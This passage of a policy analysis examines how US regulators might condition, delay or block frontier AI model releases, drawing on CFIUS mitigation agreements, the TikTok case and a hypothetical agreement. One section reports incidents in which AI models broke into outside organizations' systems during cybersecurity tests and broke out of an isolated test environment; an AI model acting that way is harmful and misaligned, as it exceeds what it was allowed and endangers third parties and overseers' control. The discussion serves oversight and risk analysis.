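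In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled American technology. This suggests that current law falls short, because the bill would have been unnecessary if the power were clear, though its supporters may only have wanted to remove doubt. The administration also weakened its own position in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule that placed some model weights on the control list.

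Sanctions law is not an obvious replacement. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the Berman Amendment bars sanctions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

No court has settled these questions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. Legion dropped the case once access returned, its law firm reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

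Even a valid letter would support only part of a release agreement. Export controls concern foreign recipients, so they give Commerce little basis for demanding safeguards against misuse by American criminals. They also exempt software that is already widely disseminated.

### The June executive order and its unpublished framework

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The benchmark does not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government's early access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer shares a covered model with other "trusted partners", whom officials may help to choose.

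The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may stay restricted to such partners, so the restriction could last indefinitely, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the question of what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree; on paper, the developer can go ahead.

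Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress says the letter sent to Anthropic ten days later starkly contradicts this clause. The two can legally coexist, because Commerce relied on export law and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. But no agency can cite the order as authority to refuse a release. Section 5(c) also denies companies any enforceable right, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for 60 days or treated a competitor better.

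The unpublished August framework might answer some of these points. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Procurement and voluntary contracts

An agency can put conditions in its contracts to buy AI. The limits of this power became clearer on August 27, 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had demanded the right to use Anthropic's models "for all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance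 of Americans.

Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which also contains the CFIUS statute, to compel the company to supply its models without the restrictions. The administration then made the designation, told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

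The court found these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It also accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes. An agency could therefore limit its purchases to developers that maintain certain safeguards, but it may not use its purchasing power to punish a developer for its opinions. A developer that declines the terms loses a federal customer but can still release its model to everyone else.

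The case also shows that a contract can achieve little without access to evidence. Anthropic's contract restricted how the department could use the model, but the company had no technical means of enforcing those restrictions and could not directly observe the department's use. A government that relied on a developer's written promises would have the same difficulty.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers' existing voluntary testing agreements with CAISI can protect the public without coercive power. An agency could go further and sign a release agreement with any willing developer, much as CFIUS signed mitigation agreements with companies before a statute authorized it to. But those companies had a strong reason to sign, because the President could already prohibit foreign acquisitions. A developer today has much less to lose by refusing.

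### Duties under state and European law

State laws already impose some binding duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). If a developer writes a release condition into its published framework, state officials can compare its conduct with that condition. However, these laws impose general duties on a class of companies and do not set up negotiations over individual models.

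The EU's AI Act comes closer to providing a power to block. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The threat of restriction could lead a developer to accept conditions for Europe, and the developer might find it simpler to apply them everywhere.

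The American state laws are less secure. In December 2025, President Trump directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws, after some Republican legislators had failed to get a moratorium through Congress (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). If one of these efforts succeeded, a federal agreement that depended on a state duty could lose its legal basis.

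### The dispute over de facto licensing

Critics use the term "de facto licensing" for a system in which developers need government approval in practice, although no law requires it. The White House rejects the description and says companies decide for themselves when to release a model. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

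The objections come from across the political spectrum. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) says the arrangement may be worse than an "FDA for AI". He opposes drug-style approval for models, but notes that the Food and Drug Administration at least follows an established process, decides on technical grounds and answers to Congress. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration does not know which safety standards would satisfy it. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies.

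*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the executive order provides the "scaffolding" for a compulsory system, because a government benchmark could determine when a model has become dangerous. Any release agreement needs such a trigger. The current benchmark is of limited use to drafters because it is classified and covers only cyber capabilities.

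Developers have asked for binding rules too. Days before the June 12 letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. These requests may be partly self-interested. Just Security warns that large developers could welcome an arrangement that makes them trusted partners and keeps smaller competitors out.

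Participation is voluntary under the executive order's text, but after June 12 no developer could assume it was free to refuse a request. Calling the system "licensing" overstates how organized it is, since a license normally involves an application, a standard and a decision the applicant can read. The distinction could matter in court. If officials got a company to sign by threatening something they had no power to do, the company might later argue that it signed under duress and that the agreement does not bind it.

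### Free speech

A developer could challenge a release condition under the First Amendment as a prior restraint, a government order that stops expression before it takes place. In the best-known precedent, the State Department refused in the 1990s to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, export the source code of his encryption program or the paper describing it, as Lawfare recounts. Bernstein won in the district court, which treated the code as speech.

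The precedent is of limited help to AI developers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the decision is not binding and that the appeals court did not extend its reasoning to object code. They consider model weights similar to object code, because weights instruct a machine and people don't read them to learn what someone else thinks. Training algorithms are more likely to receive protection, since engineers write and discuss them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly concludes that a limit on transferring dangerous weights regulates their function rather than their expression.

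Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

There is a similar disagreement about whether models' answers are protected speech. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that the answers communicate neither the developer's thoughts nor the user's, although courts still apply some scrutiny to rules that burden a tool for speaking. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's own speech.

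The legal risk therefore depends heavily on the condition. A requirement to guard the weights against theft regulates conduct. A requirement to use a classifier that blocks working attack code is somewhat harder to defend. A requirement that a model describe a government policy favorably would be very difficult to defend on any of these theories.

Procedure also affects whether an approval requirement would survive a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept approval of model releases as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing process with safeguards for the applicant. In the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required such a process to include quick decisions and prompt judicial review. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends similar protections even though it is unclear whether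 weights are speech. Developers that publish their weights may have the strongest case against an approval requirement. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### Administrative procedure and due process

Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI models would need new legislation.

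A company that challenges an agency usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. Anthropic used it successfully against the supply chain designation. It would have had more difficulty challenging the export control letter, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its judicial review provisions. A challenger has to argue instead that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

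The constitutional argument may be the better one. In the supply chain case, the court held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a fair process before the government acted, and that officials had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping it. Commerce might more easily show urgency for a model that millions of people could already use. Even CFIUS must provide a minimum of fair process. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it before the President orders it to sell its property.

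Rulemaking is also a practical obstacle, because writing a regulation can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. If Congress set the test and the procedure in a statute, an agency could use negotiated agreements to adapt the terms to each model without writing a new rule.

### Bargaining for unrelated ends

A government that can block something valuable may be tempted to ask for more than the risk requires. The U.S. Steel agreement of 2025 is a cautionary example. It gave the government a "golden share" that Dechert describes as perpetual, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the company would need the President's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or transfer jobs abroad.

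Some of these terms have a security rationale, since the military needs a domestic supply of steel. It is harder to see how keeping the company's name or the location of its headquarters would prevent any danger from a Japanese owner. CFIUS's statute requires conditions to resolve the concerns that the transaction poses, but the companies had little reason to challenge the golden share in court, because accepting it let them close the deal. Dechert expects that golden shares may become relevant for other politically sensitive or symbolic acquisitions.

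In an AI agreement, the government could demand influence over a model's answers or over who gets to use it. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples in which officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and exclude the Democratic one, or hold back a model while letting a competitor in which the President's family has invested go ahead. In the supply chain case, the court found that officials actually wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticized them.

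It is unclear whether the same hostility influenced the June 12 letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it did, while the Brennan Center notes that the administration's allies deny it. Hegseth's public celebration of the letter supports Transformer's view. But the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks later, so officials were not concerned only with Anthropic.

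### Limits that a statute could set

Published criteria would make it harder for the government to disguise an unrelated demand as a security measure. The government could publish the dangerous capabilities it looks for and the level that triggers a review, while keeping its test questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. The statute could also require every condition to address a risk found in that review, as the CFIUS statute does. A ban on certain terms, including government ownership of shares and government control over a model's political content, would also help.

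Officials should also have to give their reasons in writing. The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the problem and propose a repair, detail Anthropic says it did not get in June. Where the evidence is classified, officials could give the company a summary and send the full version to a court or congressional committees. Londoño wants officials to publish their reasoning so that outside scientists can criticize it. That seems right for most findings, although a working jailbreak would have to stay confidential until the developer had fixed it.

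An appeal is useful only if it is fast. The restrictions on Anthropic's models and on GPT-5.6 each lasted less than three weeks, so an ordinary lawsuit would have outlasted both. A statute could let an agency impose a short emergency restriction that expires unless a judge extends it. The Center for American Progress would also allow a congressional override. It describes two pending bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

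Equal treatment is the hardest of these protections to combine with negotiation, because each agreement will differ. The law can still require the same review for every model above a given capability threshold, whoever made it. Under that rule, Anthropic's complaint that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 would have needed an answer. Agencies could also publish a summary of each agreement's main terms, so a developer facing an unusual demand could see whether its competitors had received it too.

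## Deciding whether conditions can replace a ban

An agency with the power to block a model release has to decide whether conditions would make the release safe enough. CFIUS makes a similar decision whenever it finds an unresolved risk, and it sometimes concludes that no agreement would adequately address the risk. Its best-documented refusal concerned the video app TikTok, whose owner negotiated for years over a draft of about 100 pages. Some of the government's reasons for rejecting that draft would apply to an AI model, and others depended on TikTok's Chinese ownership.

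### How often CFIUS refuses

CFIUS warns companies that it may skip mitigation and recommend that the President prohibit a deal. In seven cases filed in 2025, the companies abandoned their deal either because CFIUS could not identify measures that would resolve the risk or because they declined the measures it proposed. CFIUS does not say how many of the seven were abandoned for each reason. A presidential order that prohibited a purchase and required divestment covered two more of the year's notices.

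CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements in the same year, so roughly one deal failed over mitigation for every two that passed with it. The ratio is approximate because companies refiled 14 of the withdrawn notices in 2026, and those cases could end either way. Other companies may also never have filed deals they expected CFIUS to refuse.

A refusal can be reversed. In 2025, CFIUS re-reviewed a deal that a presidential order had prohibited and adopted an agreement, which matches the history of the U.S. Steel purchase.

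### The draft TikTok agreement of 2022

TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, acquired the app Musical.ly and relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018. The U.S. government worried that Chinese officials might obtain data about TikTok's American users, who eventually numbered about 170 million, and might secretly influence which videos those users saw.

CFIUS concluded in August 2020 that TikTok could not sufficiently mitigate the risk, according to the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that later heard the case. President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the assets supporting TikTok's American operations. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so that the company and the Biden administration could negotiate. After dozens of meetings, TikTok submitted its final proposal on August 23, 2022.

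The proposal would have placed the American service under a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security. The government would have approved the subsidiary's senior managers and its three directors, and no director could have had ties to ByteDance. Oracle, an American cloud computing company, would have stored Americans' data, inspected the software and reported to the government on compliance.

The draft, printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), divided data into three classes:

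- Protected data covered most personal information about American users. It would stay in Oracle's cloud in the United States, and ByteDance could see it only under special protocols, for example in an emergency.
- Excepted data could go to ByteDance. It included data that video creators had agreed to share, engineering and business statistics, some records of online sales, and scrambled usernames and phone numbers for directing Americans to the right system.
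- Public data was whatever users had chosen to make public. It could also go to ByteDance.

Under the draft agreement, ByteDance's engineers would have kept writing TikTok's source code, partly in China, but only Oracle and the new subsidiary could have deployed it in the United States. Oracle would have had 180 days to finish its initial review of the code, and a separate inspector would have checked the review process. The companies would also have had to pay for a third-party monitor, a third-party auditor and a cybersecurity auditor.

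If TikTok broke the agreement, the government could fine it. For listed violations, such as running unreviewed code, the government could also order a "temporary stop" that had to take effect within three days. If TikTok disobeyed, the government could direct Oracle to cut off American users. TikTok called this power a "kill switch".

### Why the government rejected it

In March 2023, officials told TikTok that the proposal was insufficient and that they saw divestment as the only viable solution. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, explained why in a sworn July 2024 declaration that was part of the record before the U.S. Supreme Court (2024).

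Newman's main argument was that permitted and forbidden conduct would look the same from outside. ByteDance would receive large amounts of data for legitimate reasons, and a monitor who saw a transfer could not tell whether an engineer needed the data or a Chinese official had asked for it. TikTok employees could also "heat" a video, or manually push it to more viewers, either to increase advertising revenue or to spread propaganda, and the source code would not reveal their motive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) adds that nobody could tell in real time, from the videos shown, whether the algorithm was working normally or under malign influence.

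Newman contrasted this with an ordinary CFIUS case. If a Chinese company invests in a business near a military base, an agreement can bar Chinese citizens from the building and require a guard at the entrance and a third party to watch the camera footage. These rules are clear, and a breach leaves evidence. TikTok would not agree to comparably clear rules, such as ending all flows of American data to China.

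He also considered the task too large. ByteDance had told officials that the source code had 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing it would take three years even if ByteDance stopped changing it.

Officials could not check everything, so they would have had to trust ByteDance, and they did not. Chinese law could require the company to cooperate with the state and keep that secret. TikTok employees had also shared restricted American data on an internal messaging system with servers in China. Newman cited press reports that ByteDance auditors improperly tracked journalists' internet addresses in 2022, after TikTok had set up the new subsidiary.

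Newman found the temporary stop inadequate because alarm among intelligence agencies was not enough to let officials use it. Officials would also have to learn of a threat in time to act on it.

### TikTok's reply

Christopher Simkins, who had represented the Justice Department on CFIUS, answered Newman on TikTok's behalf in an August 2024 declaration, which is in the same U.S. Supreme Court record. He assumed that the threat from China was high and argued that the agreement would still block the ways China could exploit TikTok.

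He pointed out that the figure of 2 billion lines covered the whole platform, including its servers. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. Reviewers normally scan code automatically, read selected parts by hand and then examine only what has changed. Each heating campaign would need an identification number and the new subsidiary's approval, which would leave records for Oracle and the monitor to check.

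Simkins also thought Newman had underestimated Oracle, which would carry out the most important measures whether or not anyone trusted ByteDance. The government could decide for itself whether TikTok had violated the agreement, and he knew of no other CFIUS agreement with a unilateral remedy as strong as the temporary stop.

Simkins has the better argument on code review, because Newman demanded a perfect review that no software company carries out. He is less convincing on heating. Records could show who promoted a video and under which campaign, but propaganda promoted under a plausible commercial label might leave much the same records as an ordinary advertisement.

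Their disagreement about data was partly over the definition of "protected data." Newman wrote that protected data would regularly go to China, and Simkins replied that the draft prohibited this. But Newman's examples, including creators' data, business metrics and sales data, closely match the draft's list of excepted data. The definition made TikTok's promise easier to keep without reducing the data ByteDance received. An AI agreement could have the same flaw if, for instance, it barred a developer from sharing "model weights" but defined the term to exclude compressed copies.

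### The courts and the joint venture

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would stop app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok challenged the law and offered its draft agreement as a less restrictive alternative.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024. It treated the disputes over Oracle, source code and the temporary stop as matters of judgment, and held that overriding the government's judgment "would be wholly inappropriate" after such long negotiations. It added that involving officials in the daily operations of a major communications platform would itself raise free speech problems. According to Notice & Comment, a legal blog, Chief Judge Srinivasan reached the same result under a less demanding First Amendment test. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the government's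 concerns about data, and did not require Congress to choose the least restrictive option.

These rulings show that a company will find it very hard to persuade a court that conditions are sufficient once national security officials have examined them and found them insufficient. The rulings do not establish that the agreement would have failed.

Presidential suspensions then complicated enforcement of the law. *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) reports that the dispute ended in a deal to restructure TikTok's American operations under a majority-American joint venture. The deal came more than five years after the first order to divest, and TikTok remained available for nearly all of that time. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a negotiation ended, so an AI agency would need interim conditions and a deadline for its decision.

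### Which objections would apply to a model

Telling good conduct from bad would certainly be a problem with AI too. A security engineer and a criminal can ask a model the same question about the same program, and the answer helps both. However, TikTok's monitors would have had to guess the motives of the company they were supervising. An AI developer usually doesn't want to help the criminal, and it can check who a customer works for, examine the account's other requests and cut off access.

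Nobody can learn what a model will do by reading its weights, so direct inspection is even less informative than it would have been for TikTok's large codebase. But evaluators can ask a model the same question thousands of times and record the answers. TikTok's feed was harder to test because it depended on each viewer's behavior and on what was popular that day. Frequent updates would be a problem in both cases, since a test result may not hold for the next version.

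Officials distrusted ByteDance largely because of its exposure to Chinese law, a concern that doesn't apply to an independent American developer. Newman wrote that the Defense Department makes its own mitigation agreements only with companies it believes are motivated by profit, because they stand to lose valuable contracts if they cheat. An AI developer also wants profit, but competition may tempt it to release a model early or loosen a classifier that annoys customers. The agreement has to ensure that the developer would lose more from a violation than it would gain.

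A stop order would work faster for a hosted model than for TikTok. Anthropic withdrew both of its models on the day it received the June 12 directive. Drafters could also avoid the narrow list of triggers by allowing a short pause whenever officials present new evidence of serious danger, even if the developer has kept every promise. But Newman's concern about learning of the danger in time would remain.

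### How a model release differs from an investment

CFIUS studies a particular investor, but a public model may have millions of users the developer has never met, and some of them will have bad intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. An agency therefore has to ask how much more the model would enable people who already want to cause harm to do.

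The model's own behavior can also be a threat. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal the activity and no goal beyond the assigned exercises.

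CFIUS defines threat partly by intent, which is hard to establish for a model, so the frequency of harmful behavior is a more practical measure. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these results because its recreations, unlike the original incidents, were simulations.

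All four incidents happened in tests that Anthropic ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of its released models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. An agreement that took effect on release day would not have covered such tests. Agreements should begin earlier, cover testing and internal use, and apply even if the government prohibits the release. Similarly, when companies abandon a deal, CFIUS imposes conditions that last until the companies have finished unwinding it.

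Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. A license that forbids misuse has little effect on someone who intends to break the law. Officials would have to consider the worst plausible use over the model's useful life, including uses that become possible after someone removes its safeguards or trains it further.

Before publishing a model, a developer could offer a hosted version for several months, or give evaluators a copy without safeguards, as some developers already do for CAISI. These precautions would be excessive for a weak model, since publication also benefits outsiders, who can study the model and run it privately.

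If a rival already offers the same capability with weaker safeguards, conditions on one developer may just send dangerous users to the rival. Officials should compare the models on the specific dangerous task, because two models that both find simple software flaws may differ greatly on difficult ones. They should also judge each release against a fixed baseline, not only against the previous release, because a series of small increases can add up to a danger that nobody approved.

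### A worked example: finding software vulnerabilities

An agency could adapt CFIUS's analysis to a model release in five steps:

1. Choose one dangerous capability and specify the form of release, such as hosted access for the public or publication of the weights.
2. Identify the threats, including users, thieves and the model itself, and collect evidence for each.
3. Measure the vulnerability: what the release adds to existing tools, how easily people can get around the safeguards, and how exposed the potential victims are.
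4. Estimate the consequences, including how quickly the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
5. For each path to harm, look for a condition that would block it and work out how someone would notice if the condition failed.

If a model were much better than existing tools at finding serious flaws in widely used software, the threat would be easy to establish. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had thwarted what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI.

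Evaluators could measure how much a release would add to the public's ability to find software flaws by giving the new model and the best public model the same 100 programs with known flaws. If the public model finds five flaws and the new model finds 40, the release would add a lot. If both find 40, it would add little, at least on this test.

They would then test the safeguards. An attacker who makes 500 attempts against a classifier that blocks 99 percent of them would still get about five through, so the developer would also need to limit repeated attempts and suspend suspicious accounts.

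The harm from releasing a model that can find software flaws depends largely on how quickly those flaws are repaired. A flaw in a popular program endangers everyone who runs it until its maker issues a patch and users install it. The same model can help defenders find the flaw first, so a ban would also make software harder to secure. Giving defenders early access could reduce the harm from a later public release.

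| Path to harm | Possible conditions | Evidence of failure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of the public asks the hosted model for attack code. | A classifier, limits on repeated attempts and suspension of accounts | Test requests that get through, or suspicious patterns of use | Release with conditions |
| An employee of a vetted organization misuses a version with fewer safeguards. | A list of named users and records of their activity | Unusual activity in the records | Release to a short list, with conditions |
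| A thief copies the weights. | Strong security wherever the developer stores them | Possibly none | Delay until security is adequate |
| The model attacks an outside system during a test. | Isolated test systems and live monitoring | Unexpected network connections | Set conditions on testing before any release |
| A criminal downloads published weights. | None that work after publication | Often none until an attack | Withhold the weights while important software remains unpatched |

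The same model can thus receive different decisions for different forms of release, and a single verdict on whether it is "safe" would hide those differences.

### When to permit, condition, delay or prohibit

An agency could apply the following rule to each form of release:

- Permit it if it adds little to what dangerous users can already do, or if existing law adequately deals with the added risk.
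- Allow it with conditions if they would block most of the harm on every serious path, an outsider could detect a failure, and someone could stop the harm in time.
- Delay it if one of these requirements is missing but specific work could meet it by a stated date. The work might be a further test, a stronger classifier or a set of software patches.
- Prohibit it if it could cause severe harm, no available condition would block that harm, and there is no realistic prospect that a delay would produce one.

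To judge whether someone could stop the harm "in time", officials can add the time needed to notice a failure to the time needed to stop it. The total must be shorter than the time serious harm would take to occur. TikTok's draft agreement required the parties to report a violation within one day of learning about it, and a temporary stop would have taken effect within three days of an order. Officials could therefore have stopped the app within about four days of somebody discovering a violation if they ordered the stop at once, but they doubted that anybody would discover one. For a model that finds software flaws, monthly reports would be far too slow if attackers could use a flaw within a day, but automatic alerts and immediate account suspensions might be fast enough.

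When officials refuse a release, their written reasons should name the path to harm they could not close. Almost no software can be verified perfectly, so a general complaint about verification could justify refusing any release.

The most serious objection is that the rule covers only dangers already identified. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. A government agency with less access would probably have missed the problem too, and might have allowed the release with conditions that did not address it.

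Releasing a model to a small group first helps somewhat, because unexpected problems can appear while the developer can still withdraw it. It does not help with harm during internal testing or once the weights are public. In both cases, officials have good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety in advance, although they will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no harm.

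## Writing the terms and setting their duration

Officials who allow a conditional release have to write conditions that somebody can check. A promise to "prevent misuse" is too vague. A developer can't control what millions of users try to do, and nobody could say at the end of a month whether it had kept the promise. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes the 2025 terms as requiring "specific and verifiable actions". CFIUS tells companies under mitigation that their controls should be "operational and measurable", with clear responsibility for them inside the company.

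### Turning a goal into a term

An outsider can check a term more easily if it specifies:

- the object, meaning the exact system, data or group of users that the term covers;
- the action the developer must take;
- the person responsible for taking it;
- the evidence that will show whether it happened;
- the deadline; and
- the consequence of failure.

Suppose officials fear that members of the public will use a hosted model to write attack code, and the developer plans to block such requests with a safety classifier. A drafter could turn "prevent misuse" into this term:

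> The head of safeguards shall run the cyber classifier on every request to the public version. Each month the monitoring agency shall submit 1,000 test requests for attack code, and the public version shall refuse at least 980. If it refuses fewer, the head of safeguards shall report the result within one day and arrange a new test within seven days. If the public version fails again, the company shall suspend it until it passes.

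The developer can comply with this term even if a criminal gets past the classifier, and the agency can act on a failed test without waiting for someone to be harmed.

The pass mark needs care because chance affects any test result. If the test requests are varied enough to count as independent, safeguards that stop exactly 98 percent of attack requests on average would fail this test more than four times in ten. Those that stop 99 percent would almost always pass, and those that stop 97 percent would pass about one time in 30. With only 100 requests and the same pass mark, the 97 percent safeguards would pass about four times in ten. The developer should therefore aim well above the contractual threshold, and the agency should test with many requests.

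A developer could also pass by making its model refuse almost every question about programming, so the term needs a second limit on how many harmless requests the safeguards may block. The test requests should stay secret.

Some duties don't suit a pass mark. Each suspicious customer is different, for example, so a drafter can't sensibly require 98 percent of investigations to reach the right answer. The drafter can instead require a procedure, such as a review by a trained analyst within four hours and a written reason for closing the case. An outsider can then check the times and read a sample of the reasons, although a careless analyst might still write plausible ones.

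### Translating CFIUS's sample measures

CFIUS wrote the sample measures in its July 2026 risk matrix for foreign investment in American businesses, but several have a reasonable equivalent for a model release.

| CFIUS sample measure | Equivalent for a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on physical and logical access to data and systems | User tiers with different identity checks and safeguards | Most users are strangers to the developer. |
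| Periodic source code reviews and testing | Repeated tests of the safeguards | Reading the weights reveals little, so testers must try to get past the safeguards. |
| Plans and policies that CFIUS must approve, and requirements to maintain existing processes | Rules for updating the model and its safeguards | Developers make changes often, and some are urgent. |
| Continued supply for a specified period | Continued access for people who defend computer systems | The same access could help an attacker. |
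| Restrictions on access to properties | Security for the model weights | A thief may never enter the building. |
| Segregation of protected technology | Separate servers and accounts for a less restricted version | Both versions may use the same weights. |
| Vetting of outside vendors | Vetting of cloud providers and resellers | A reseller may hide the final user from the developer. |
| Governance structures that limit foreign influence | No close equivalent for an American-owned developer | The danger usually comes from users, thieves or the model itself. |

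The lowest user tier might require only an email address and have the strictest safeguards, while a higher tier might require proof of a customer's identity and employer. The agreement should specify who can move a customer up a tier and on what evidence. Otherwise the decision may fall to a salesperson who wants to keep a large account.

Developers already assess whether their safeguards reduce risk as intended, and they usually combine several layers of protection, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. An agreement would add a fixed schedule, test requests from an outside party and a consequence for failure. The tests should cover the complete service, since one layer may block a request that gets past another.

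CFIUS sometimes requires a company to wait for the government's non-objection before it moves stored data. If an AI developer had to wait like this before every update, it couldn't block a jailbreak quickly. A better rule would let the developer tighten a safeguard at once and tell the agency afterward. The developer would have to repeat the tests and wait for non-objection before it changed the weights, weakened a safeguard or gave the model new tools, since tools such as internet access can make a model more capable without any change to its weights.

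Supply assurance belongs in a mitigation agreement because a security team that relies on a model to find flaws is worse off if the model becomes unavailable overnight, as Mythos 5 did in June. The agreement should settle in advance whether an order to stop the public version also ends defenders' access.

Visitor rules are the CFIUS terms that match frontier AI least closely. CFIUS can require approval before a foreign national visits a site, but someone stealing model weights is more likely to use an employee's password. The equivalent term for an AI developer has to cover remote logins, contractors and data leaving the servers, as well as physical access to the server room.

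### A hypothetical agreement

Alder is an imaginary American developer, and Alder 4 is its newest model. In a test on 100 programs with known flaws, Alder 4 finds 40 of the flaws, compared with five for the best publicly available model. Alder wants to offer two hosted versions. Anyone can use the public version, which has a classifier that blocks requests for attack code. The partner version lacks that classifier, and Alder will offer it only to 100 vetted organizations that defend important software and networks. Alder will not publish the weights.

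In this example, Congress has given a federal agency the power to block the release and negotiate terms. The agreement takes effect 30 days before the release so that it covers the final tests. The numbers below are illustrative, and real ones would depend on the risk analysis.

| No. | Term | Responsible person | Evidence | Deadline and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public version refuses at least 980 of 1,000 secret requests for attack code and no more than 50 of 1,000 harmless programming requests. | Head of safeguards | Monthly test results and records that the classifier was running | Alder retests within seven days of a failure. After a second failure it suspends the public version until it passes. |
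| 2 | Only the 100 organizations on an agreed list may use the partner version. | Head of partner access | The list, contracts and account records | The agency has five business days to object to a new name. Alder closes an unlisted account within one hour of finding it. |
| 3 | Each partner gives access to no more than 50 named employees, each with a personal login, and may not resell it. | Head of partner access | Lists of users and login records | Partners remove departing employees within one day. Alder suspends a partner after a second breach. |
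| 4 | An analyst reviews every serious misuse alert and suspends the account if the suspicion is reasonable. | Head of threat investigations | Alert times, decisions and written reasons | Reviews start within four hours. If Alder misses this deadline for more than 5 percent of alerts in a month, it admits no new users until it catches up. |
| 5 | Alder keeps every copy of the weights on listed systems, and two approved employees must authorize each new copy. | Head of security | An inventory of copies, approvals and network records | Alder reports an unexplained copy within four hours and isolates the system that holds it. |
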